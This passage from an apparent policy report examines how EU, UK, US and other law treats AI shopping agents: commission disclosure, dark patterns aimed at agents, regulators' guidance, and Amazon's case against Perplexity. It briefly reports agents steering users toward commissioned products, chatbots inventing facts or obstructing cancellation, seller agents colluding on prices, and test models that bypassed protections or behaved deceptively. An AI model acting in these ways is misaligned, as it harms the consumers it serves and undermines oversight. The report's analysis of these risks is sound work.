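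If the agent chooses A, it can order the kettle at once. The consumer may not know which kettle it chose until the order confirmation arrives. According to the proposal's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), using an agent does not waive the consumer's usual rights, even when the agent acts fully autonomously. For most online purchases in the EU, those rights include 14 days to change their mind.

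If the agent chooses B, it must stop, disclose the payment, give the main details of the purchase and wait for the consumer to answer. If the consumer is asleep, the kettle purchase is delayed until morning. If the consumer refuses, the agent can go back and buy A.

The consumer learns from the request that the provider has a reason to prefer B, but not necessarily that A exists, because the information concerns the contract the agent is proposing. A consumer who sees only a decent kettle at a fair price may well approve it. If a rule also required the agent to show the best option that pays no commission, the consumer could compare the two.

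### Whether confirmation would stop steering

The earlier ranking rule, fit + w × commission, gives a rough idea of how much a confirmation would change. At w = 3, B scores 76 + 3 × 2 = 82 and ranks above A, which scores 80.

Under Article 26(4)(b), the provider earns the €2 only if the consumer approves. If p is the probability of approval, the expected commission is €2 × p, and B's score becomes:

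76 + 3 × (2 × p) = 76 + 6p

The provider still does better with B than with A whenever p is above two-thirds, so the confirmation would stop it from steering people to B only if more than a third of them refused.

Existing evidence suggests that fewer would. The consumer asked for a kettle, and B is a good one. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices. Users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of permission requests. Both settings differ somewhat from this one, and a consumer who has told an agent not to ask, and then gets a message about a commission, might pay more attention than someone who sees such messages all day.

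The interruption could have a larger effect than the disclosure. Suppose a consumer gives an agent full autonomy and it makes ten purchases a month. If the agent earns a commission on eight of them, it will interrupt the consumer eight times, while a rival funded by subscriptions won't interrupt at all. Legal 500 says this makes "autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". A provider that wants to sell autonomy would have a reason to turn down commissions.

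That incentive is much weaker when consumers confirm every purchase anyway. The disclosure only adds a line to a request they would have received without it, and they are the people most likely to have stopped reading. The rule therefore puts less pressure on providers whose customers wanted to keep control than on those whose customers delegate fully.

The prompts could also become so common that people dismiss them, as they do with cookie banners. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes that comparison in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, but about the proposal's off switches for addictive features, and doesn't discuss agents in detail. The comparison only partly fits agents, since a provider can avoid the prompts by refusing commissions. But if every popular agent takes commissions, consumers won't be able to escape the prompts by switching from one popular agent to another.

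Article 26(4)(b) also does not address bias that nobody has paid for. An agent that picks a kettle because it appeared in the top row of the page has no conflict of interest to disclose, and under full autonomy it can buy the kettle without asking the consumer.

### Whether a flat fee counts

Legal 500 describes the trigger as "any payment for proposing a contract" or any conflict of interest with the merchant. The recitals give sponsored suggestions and product preferences as examples. This wording clearly covers some business models but is harder to apply to others.

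| What the provider earns | What it gives the provider a reason to do | Would the agent have to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| €2 from B's seller alone | Choose B over A | Yes |
| €1 from every participating merchant per sale | Buy something, and avoid shops that don't take part | Probably, if "any payment" means what it appears to mean |
| 3% of the price from every participating merchant | Choose dearer kettles | Probably |
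| A yearly fee from merchants for a place in the catalogue | Leave out shops that don't pay | Unclear, since no payment is for a particular contract |
| Profit on a kettle it makes itself | Choose its own kettle | Probably, as a conflict of interest |
| A monthly subscription from the consumer | Keep the consumer happy | No |

The case for exempting a flat fee is that it gives the agent no reason to prefer B if A's seller pays the same €1. Without an exemption, an agent funded by checkout fees would have to ask the consumer every time, and only agents with another source of income could act autonomously. People who can't afford a subscription would then be the ones interrupted. Some of them may also have little time, and so stand to gain the most from delegating.

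But a flat fee can still bias the provider's choice. If the fee is 3% of the price, the provider earns €1.50 on a €50 kettle and €0.90 on a €30 one, so it has a reason to choose the more expensive kettle. Even a fixed fee of €1 gives it a reason to overlook a shop that refuses to pay. An exemption might be safe for a fixed fee that hardly any merchant refuses, but a broader exemption would encourage providers to redesign their commissions as fees.

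Advertising raises a similar problem. If buying from a merchant that advertises with the provider is a conflict of interest, an ad-funded agent might have to ask the consumer about a large share of its purchases. If it isn't, a merchant could reward the provider by buying ads. The text would be clearer if it specified which financial ties count and how recent they have to be.

### When the merchant is automated too

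Article 27 relaxes the merchant's duties to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated. If the florist's agent sells a bouquet to the consumer's agent, a page laid out for human readers is of little use.

Consumers still need the contract information when an agent buys for them. If they have chosen to confirm purchases, their agent has to present the main details before they commit. Under full autonomy, no person sees anything before the contract exists, so a consumer who later wants to know whether a flower order renews every month depends on what the two agents recorded. It is therefore safer to relax the rules on how merchants deliver the terms than the requirement that consumers receive them. Otherwise, merchants could reduce their duties by using software to make sales.

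### Why financial services are left out

Article 26 does not apply to financial services, which in EU consumer law normally means banking, credit, insurance, investment and payment services. The proposal also keeps the existing exceptions for the sector, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so member states can still impose stricter rules. Separate EU laws regulate the sale of many of these products.

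Leaving them to those laws avoids overlapping duties, but it could put parts of a single transaction under different rules. Suppose an agent books a flight and adds €12 of travel insurance. Article 26 would govern the flight, including any commission from the airline, but not the insurance, even if the insurer paid the provider more than the airline did. The consumer has chosen one autonomy setting and may reasonably expect it to cover both purchases.

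### Whether Article 10 protects an agent that is misled

Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the florist's own shop.

The ban comes with a blacklist of practices that would always be unfair. Dolejš counts 62, ten of them dark patterns. These include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making a highlighted option look like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal also lists fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. She argues that many of these designs were already illegal but spread anyway, because regulators had to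 prove each case through a complex assessment. A 2022 study for the Commission supports her argument. It found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps, according to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*.

An agent would benefit from these bans whenever the same page could mislead a person. If the florist may not show people a false "Only 2 left", agents won't read it either. The difficult case is still the false countdown in the page's code that only software can read.

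On a narrow reading, Article 10 doesn't cover that countdown because the countdown deceives no consumer. On a broader reading, the agent's purchase counts as the consumer's economic behaviour, which the countdown distorted by making the agent overpay. Legal 500 interprets the proposal to mean that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer, which supports a premise of the broader reading. But a florist facing a large fine would argue that "consumers" means people, as it always has in this field.

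The European Law Institute's model rules protect the digital assistant itself, whether or not a person would have noticed the trick, so the argument doesn't arise under them. Adding "or an automated system acting for them" after "consumers" in Article 10 would have much the same effect.

The Commission might also try to close the gap later. Article 10 would let it add dark patterns to the blacklist through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. But delegated acts cannot settle a law's essential elements, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be arguments about where that limit lies. Whether the law protects software as well as people looks like an essential element, so amending the proposal now would be safer than relying on a delegated act.

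### What would change for merchants' chatbots

Several provisions could limit how a merchant's chatbot pressures consumers. Article 10 probably covers chatbots, because EU law usually treats any software that a trader uses to deal with consumers as an online interface. If so, the florist's chatbot that keeps asking a departing customer to reconsider would risk breaking the blacklist, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that these requests made the customer stay. The Act would also make digital subscriptions easier to cancel and guarantee access to human customer service, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

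Under the proposal, a trader would have to send a reminder when a free trial ends, and a paid contract would start only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at that point. Busch welcomes this in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' statements, but objects that the rule would not cover a trial costing a symbolic €1. If a fully autonomous agent can give the confirmation, a trial the consumer has forgotten may still become a paid subscription.

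Article 17 comes closer to covering companion apps that try to keep users from ending a conversation. It covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain interactions with AI. Businesses would mostly have to let consumers turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal would prefer them to be off by default. She notes that 58% of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in.

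Article 13 bans personalised prices based on profiling only if the prices are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A shop that learned an ordinary adult's spending limit from their agent could still charge them just under that limit without breaking the article.

### Proof and penalties

A breach of any duty in the new chapter would be unfair in itself, which would make hidden commissions much easier to punish. A regulator would no longer have to show that the agent would otherwise have recommended A. Under Article 26(4)(b), it would only need to show that the provider had a payment or conflict of interest, and that the agent bought the kettle without disclosing this and getting the consumer's confirmation. The provider would have broken the law by not asking, even if most consumers would have approved B.

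The Commission currently coordinates national authorities in large consumer cases but can't enforce the rules itself. A parallel reform of the enforcement rules would let it do so for infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU. It could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable.

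For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, €1 billion of it in the countries concerned, the Commission's maximum fine would be €600 million, while a national maximum set at the 4% floor would be €40 million. A florist that sells in one country would normally face enforcement only by its national authority.

### Early reactions

Most of the first responses concerned other parts of the Act. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, backed the proposal the day before its publication as a way to give people back control over their time and money online, but did not mention agents. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had put the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. The Commission estimates that the new measures could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, but neither figure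 measures harm from agents.

Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist but argues that the Act still leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested and profit from. Her objection also applies to Article 26. The consumer has to choose a setting, keep it up to date and judge each disclosed commission, whereas a stricter law could ban agents from taking commissions. A ban would stop commissions from steering agents' choices without relying on consumers' attention, but it would also end free agents that depend on commissions. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes blunter critics, who accuse the Commission of choosing "to bow to the tech bros".

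The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) criticised the extra bureaucracy and called for more consistent enforcement of existing laws. The argument for enforcement is fair for ordinary dark patterns, many of which were already illegal. It is less persuasive for agents, because better enforcement can't settle whether an agent may give a consent that the law requires from a consumer.

Among academics, Busch is the most enthusiastic about the Act. He calls it the largest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years and considers the rules on shopping agents particularly important. According to Dolejš, Busch also considers them the proposal's most innovative part and hopes that the disclosure duty will keep agents from becoming "double agents". His view carries weight because he has studied the subject closely, but he is not a detached judge because the Commission relied on his work. Sibony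 and colleagues leave agents for later assessment. They point out that the Act's title is misleading, because the Act would also govern unfair practices offline, and they want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, not just its digital part.

### What has to happen before the rules apply

Neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position by 12 November. Both had already asked for action in general terms. Parliament had passed resolutions on addictive design, targeted advertising and dark patterns, and in February 2026 the Council recognised a need to close gaps in the law. Those requests don't show how either will vote on Articles 26 and 27.

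Once the two agree, the Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *EU Internet Law & Policy Blog* calls that short for a law requiring businesses to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet. For agents, the wait before agreement may matter more than those 12 months. *Digitalregeln* reports a timetable under which the whole Act would bind businesses by 2030. Until then, the current directive, with its uncertainties, continues to govern what agents buy.

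## What regulators in Britain, the United States and elsewhere have done

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have sanctioned a company because an AI agent manipulated the consumer it was acting for. Outside the EU, regulators have mostly published research and guidance, and their investigations of AI companies have concentrated on security and privacy. Britain has given the most attention to agents that shop. It has relied on existing law, while the European Commission has proposed new rules.

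### The CMA's research and its advice to businesses

On 9 March 2026 the CMA published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, and a separate guide for businesses. In the paper, the CMA lists the "faithful servant" problem first and adds that an agent tuned for engagement or sales could use dark patterns on its own user. The CMA treats mistakes separately, since even a faithful agent can invent a fact or switch someone to the wrong energy tariff. It also warns of discrimination, over-reliance, lock-in and poor protection of personal data.

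Another risk on the list is collusion between sellers' agents. If rival shops let agents set their prices, the agents might learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable and keep prices high, even though no human agreed to it. Consumers could then overpay even if their own agents acted only in their interest.

The CMA offers little evidence of how often any of this happens. It tested no agents, and its example of a shopping-and-finance agent is invented. It calls the arrival of fully autonomous personal agents highly uncertain. Its caution made sense in March, when few people could buy anything through an agent, but some measurements already existed. Cuvin and colleagues, for instance, had published tests of agents on misleading pages in 2025.

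The CMA also has mixed views on the law. It says at the start of the paper that agents raise questions about whether current consumer protections are fit for purpose, but at the end it calls those protections a strong foundation. It opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" for AI.

The guide, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), starts from the principle that a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The CMA then asks businesses to take four steps:

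- **Tell** customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions, and don't exaggerate what it can do.
- **Train** the agent to respect customers' rights, to avoid misleading them through what it says or leaves out, and to obtain any consent the law requires. Test it before release.
- **Monitor** its work, with a person checking its decisions.
- **Refine** it quickly when something goes wrong, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable ones.

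Under this guidance, the florist whose chatbot invented an account review couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody told the chatbot to lie. The florist should have tested for such replies, looked for them in real conversations and corrected them.

The CMA recommends methods such as A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system, but this could backfire if a business applies it carelessly. If the florist tests two cancellation chatbots and keeps the one that loses fewer subscribers, it may select the more obstructive one. It would be safer to measure how many of the people who asked to cancel managed to do so.

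Three of the guide's four worked examples concern agents that act for a seller, in marketing, refunds and customer service. The fourth agent, run by a comparison service, is closer to a consumer's agent. It asks people what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. By that standard, a provider that earns a commission on kettle B should say so. None of the examples covers a shop whose page misleads somebody else's agent.

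The guide is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's commentary *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). But the CMA can fine a business that breaks the underlying consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate consumers.

### What the four digital regulators added

The DRCF's foresight paper, published on 31 March, is also research, and the forum says it should not be read as policy. The paper draws on desk research, workshops, future scenarios and responses to a call for views. On steering, the DRCF says that undisclosed partnerships might shape what an agent does, and suggests that disclosure could help. It also wants clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a human before going ahead.

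The paper's most practical contribution is to show how many regulators one shopping agent can involve:

| Regulator | What it might examine in a shopping agent |
|---|---|
| CMA | Whether the agent misleads its user, and whether its provider restricts competition |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Whether the agent provides a regulated financial service |
| Information Commission (ICO) | Whether it uses only the personal data it needs, and keeps that data secure |
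| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Whether duties on online safety or network security apply |

All four agree that existing British law covers agents, though applying it may be difficult. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises an April blog post in which the DRCF warned that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control faster than oversight could adapt. Companies had asked for rules that focus on outcomes and vary with an agent's level of autonomy. Smaller companies also told the DRCF they needed more clarity about data protection law.

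In October the ICO began making enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute, after reports that agents under test had bypassed protections and reached outside systems (Neely, *AI agents*, 2026). The enquiries were not about shopping, and the ICO had found nobody in breach. It also opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code, which would carry more weight in court than ordinary guidance. Although the code would be about data protection, it could limit what a provider learns about a consumer's budget and habits, and so how precisely the provider can steer that consumer.

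On 30 October the four regulators then published a joint position in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They explained how existing law applies to personal agents, what work each had under way and how they would cooperate. The statement clarifies existing duties but does not create new ones. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter in which the regulators told ministers what they expected of companies launching these products.

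They complained that engagement from those companies had not been "consistently early or open", as Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score*. Loosemore also criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, and fears that technology companies will set the norms if it waits.

### Meta's launch of Muse in Britain

On 24 November 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said Meta had told it about the launch several weeks in advance, and it had pressed the company to reflect consumers' legal rights in its terms. Meta then changed the terms to make them fairer. The CMA did not accuse Meta of breaking the law or publish a list of the changes. It is still talking to the company and is reviewing how Muse works in practice.

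The statement is more specific about consumers' agents than the March guide. The CMA expects a provider to explain an agent's risks at sign-up and during use, including the risks of giving it more access or autonomy. Users must be able to control the agent easily. The terms must match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. For example, a provider that advertises an agent as a trustworthy shopper would risk falling short of these expectations if its small print made the user pay for every mistake.

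Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA warned that a company whose agent carries out regulated financial activities is not exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). Companies must check whether their agents give financial advice, promote financial products or provide payment services.

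The CMA also suggests that consumers check an agent's settings at sign-up and regularly afterwards, and perhaps start slowly. With the ICO, it tells people they can begin with the most limited mode and should check whether a permission covers one task or is ongoing. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the kind of attention that people in Yan's experiment often failed to give, even under rules they had written themselves.

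The DRCF regulators have set up an online form where people can describe their experiences with Muse or other agents. It should help them learn about wrong orders, confusing settings and agents that spent too much. It will be much less useful for detecting hidden steering, because someone whose agent chose kettle B for the commission still gets a working kettle and sees no problem to report.

### What the FTC is investigating

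In the United States, the FTC is investigating AI companies for possible breaches of consumer protection law, but nothing it has made public connects the inquiry to steering or purchases. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The subpoenas followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), which says the inquiry began in the summer.

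On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC also has powers over how companies charge and whether they mislead users, so the inquiry could turn to shopping. The marketing documents might matter if a company had promised neutral advice while taking commissions. The investigation currently concerns other problems and has produced no finding against either company.

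An earlier FTC inquiry came closer to addressing manipulation. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' engagement. The inquiry was a market study focused on children and teenagers, and it concerned companion chatbots, not shopping agents.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that businesses that use AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, PYMNTS reported in *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His position matches the CMA's comparison with employees, and would leave the florist responsible for its chatbot.

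It is less clear how far Ferguson would go against a company that only supplies the technology. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls Ferguson's 2024 dissent in a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool would stretch the FTC's authority and discourage innovation. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

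A provider that takes a hidden commission couldn't rely on his objection, because the provider itself arranges and profits from the steering. A provider whose agent fell for a florist's false countdown would have a stronger case, since the florist did the deceiving.

### The cancellation rule and state law

The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have limited merchants' use of chatbots. It would have required businesses to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. Businesses could not have made customers deal with a live or virtual representative to cancel unless they had dealt with one to sign up. A florist, for example, could not have made someone who subscribed through a web form use a chatbot to cancel.

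A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives that the law requires for rules with a large economic impact. The court objected to the procedure, so the agency could try again, and in March 2026 it restarted the process by asking for public comments. ROSCA still requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, but it has no provision specific to chatbots. The FTC would therefore have to argue in each case that, for example, a chatbot that asks "are you sure?" five times does not provide a simple way to cancel.

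US state law applies to shopping agents mainly through statutes with a broader purpose. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, allows two pieces of software to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. This settles a question that Busch considers open in EU law. But the Act makes the order binding without protecting the agent from manipulation. It also lets a consumer undo some mistakes made while dealing with a seller's software if the software gave no chance to correct them, but this provision refers to an error by the individual, so a court would have to decide whether it covers an error by the individual's agent.

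Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the company's conduct caused the harm.

Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Unlike the FTC's subpoenas, the suit is an enforcement action, but it does not concern what the chatbot persuaded people to buy.

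### Singapore and Canada

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, an early example of guidance written specifically for agents. The authority recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data, and requiring human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people come to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a while. These measures would do more to protect consumers from an agent's mistakes than from a provider that steers them on purpose, because the provider decides which actions need approval and what to tell the user when asking for it.

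In Canada, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied ordinary law to a merchant's chatbot in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for it, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

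The tribunal reached this result without any law on AI, which supports the British view that existing rules can deal with new software. But the case was easy in one respect, because the customer had a copy of what the chatbot wrote and the airline's own website contradicted it. A customer whose agent left out the best kettle without saying so would have neither kind of evidence.

### The nearest thing to a sanction

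One American case ended in a penalty for a company that sold software to act for consumers. DoNotPay offered subscribers a "robot lawyer" that would write legal documents and help them in disputes. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In February 2025 the agency finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that the service performs as well as a human lawyer.

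The FTC penalised the advertising, not any manipulation by the software. The case is still relevant to shopping agents, because a provider that promises "the best deal every time" needs some basis for the promise. If its agent ranks offers by commission, the promise is false, and a regulator can challenge the advertisement without reconstructing individual purchases.

The lack of sanctions so far is weak evidence that agents treat their users well, because there are ordinary explanations for it. By early December, Muse had been on sale in Britain for less than two weeks and ChatGPT Wallet had existed for about three weeks, while consumer investigations often take years. The security incidents were also more visible and more alarming than overpriced purchases.

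### Existing law compared with new rules

The strongest argument for applying existing law is speed. The CMA used it to get Meta to change its terms within weeks, whereas the EU's proposed rules on agents might not bind businesses until 2030. General rules are also hard to avoid. British law applies regardless of whether a product is an "automated system" or how independently it acts, so a provider can't escape it by redesigning its agent to fall outside a definition.

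But the Muse episode also shows that this approach has drawbacks. Nobody has published the changes to Meta's terms, so outsiders can't judge how much fairer the terms became, and other providers can't copy the changes. Meta's reporting scheme with the ICO is voluntary. Early talks also work best with a large company that tells the regulator about its plans, and the four regulators had just complained that not every company does. Regulators will rarely get the chance to talk to a small seller, such as a florist, before it hides a false countdown in its page.

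A specific rule makes a breach easier to prove. The CMA would normally have to show that a hidden commission was likely to change consumers' decisions, while the EU proposal would remove that requirement. A specific rule also makes it clearer to honest providers what they may do, but it covers only the problem its drafters foresaw.

In the United States, a draft bill takes a third approach, a standard of loyalty. According to a summary by Senator Warner's office (2026), the AI AGENT Act would require an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests before its own. Read strictly, this standard would stop a provider from giving any weight to its commission when it ranks kettles, whereas the EU proposal would let the provider do so and then ask the consumer to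 approve the result.

The strictness of the American duty would depend on how the word "like" is interpreted. Traditional fiduciaries can often accept a payment if the client knows about it and agrees. If the same exception applied here, the provider could disclose the €2 on kettle B, get a quick "yes" and keep the money, much as under the EU proposal. Without that exception, the duty would in effect ban such commissions.

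Regulators could get some of the benefits of a specific rule without waiting for legislation. The CMA could add an example to its guide in which a fully autonomous agent buys a product that earns the agent's provider an undisclosed commission, and state that it would treat this as a likely breach. Courts could disagree, because the guide isn't binding, but providers would know which conduct the CMA planned to pursue.

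## Whether merchants and banks may exclude consumers' agents

A duty of loyalty protects consumers only if the loyal agent can access shops' sites. Suppose a kettle costs $44 at the largest online shop and $38 at a small one. An independent agent that can read both sites will find the cheaper offer. If the large shop admits only its own assistant, it has little reason to have that assistant mention the small shop. The independent agent can't see the large shop's prices, which will sometimes be lower. Consumers can still compare the two shops themselves, but that is the work they wanted to delegate.

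Exclusion also influences which agent people choose. An independent agent, however honest, is of little use to someone who does most of their shopping and banking with companies that refuse outside agents.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet. Its built-in Assistant can browse and buy products inside a user's password-protected Amazon account at the user's direction, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Software can identify itself to a website with a line of text called a "user-agent string". Perplexity declined to send one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

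Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its purchases broke Amazon's terms of service.

On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not customers had. The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it while considering Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

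Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Perplexity's Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath (2026), *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in a brief that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, joined (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)).

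On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

### Who accesses the shop

The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges first had to decide who was accessing Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their answer that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which means that any access is legally by the person using it. On the evidence before the court, users rather than Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers, through their own computers and with the Assistant's help. Perplexity therefore probably did not break the law by lacking Amazon's permission.

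The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA, which is a criminal law as well as a civil one, might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an agent. Courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused, which counted against that reading. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

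Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The same appeals court held there that a platform could revoke another company's access even when users had willingly shared their accounts with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges in Amazon's case distinguished the precedent because Power Ventures had accessed Facebook itself, whereas Comet's users accessed Amazon.

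That distinction makes an agent's legal position depend on how its provider built it. Some agents run in a browser on the provider's servers, so their visits to a shop come from the provider's computers. Such an agent resembles Power Ventures more closely than Comet does. Two consumers could give identical instructions to buy a kettle, and only one provider might need the shop's permission, because of a technical difference that neither consumer can see. Even Comet is a mixed case, since its Assistant relies on instructions from servers as well as from its user, as Ropes & Gray notes.

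### What the court left undecided

The court limited its decision to "access" under the computer-crime laws and to the evidence before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as the law of torts (civil wrongs). It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one accessing a site. The law firm ZwillGen expects this question to become important as agents grow more autonomous.

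The ruling also does not require Amazon to admit anyone. Amazon can no longer count on the CFAA to stop an agent like Comet, but it can still try to detect and block one. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service for users. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* suggests that future disputes may therefore move to contract law.

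This could shift the legal risk from the provider to the consumer. If Amazon's terms forbid outside agents, a customer who uses one breaks the contract and might lose a long-held account. In comments below McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warns that people could accidentally take on legal risk if every website set its own conditions. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that clearly refuses agents, since sites need that power to stop hostile attacks. He notes that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets, and wonders whether Amazon might beat Perplexity on similar grounds.

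Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something the company had told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). New evidence could matter a great deal, because the August decision rested on the facts then available.

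Amazon also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store in September. The case against Perplexity was still pending in the district court in early December, and there appears to be no final judgment on whether Comet may shop on Amazon.

### Why American banks are restricting agents

Three of the largest US banks announced limits on AI agents in October 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still give some data services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It believes a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would also block agents.

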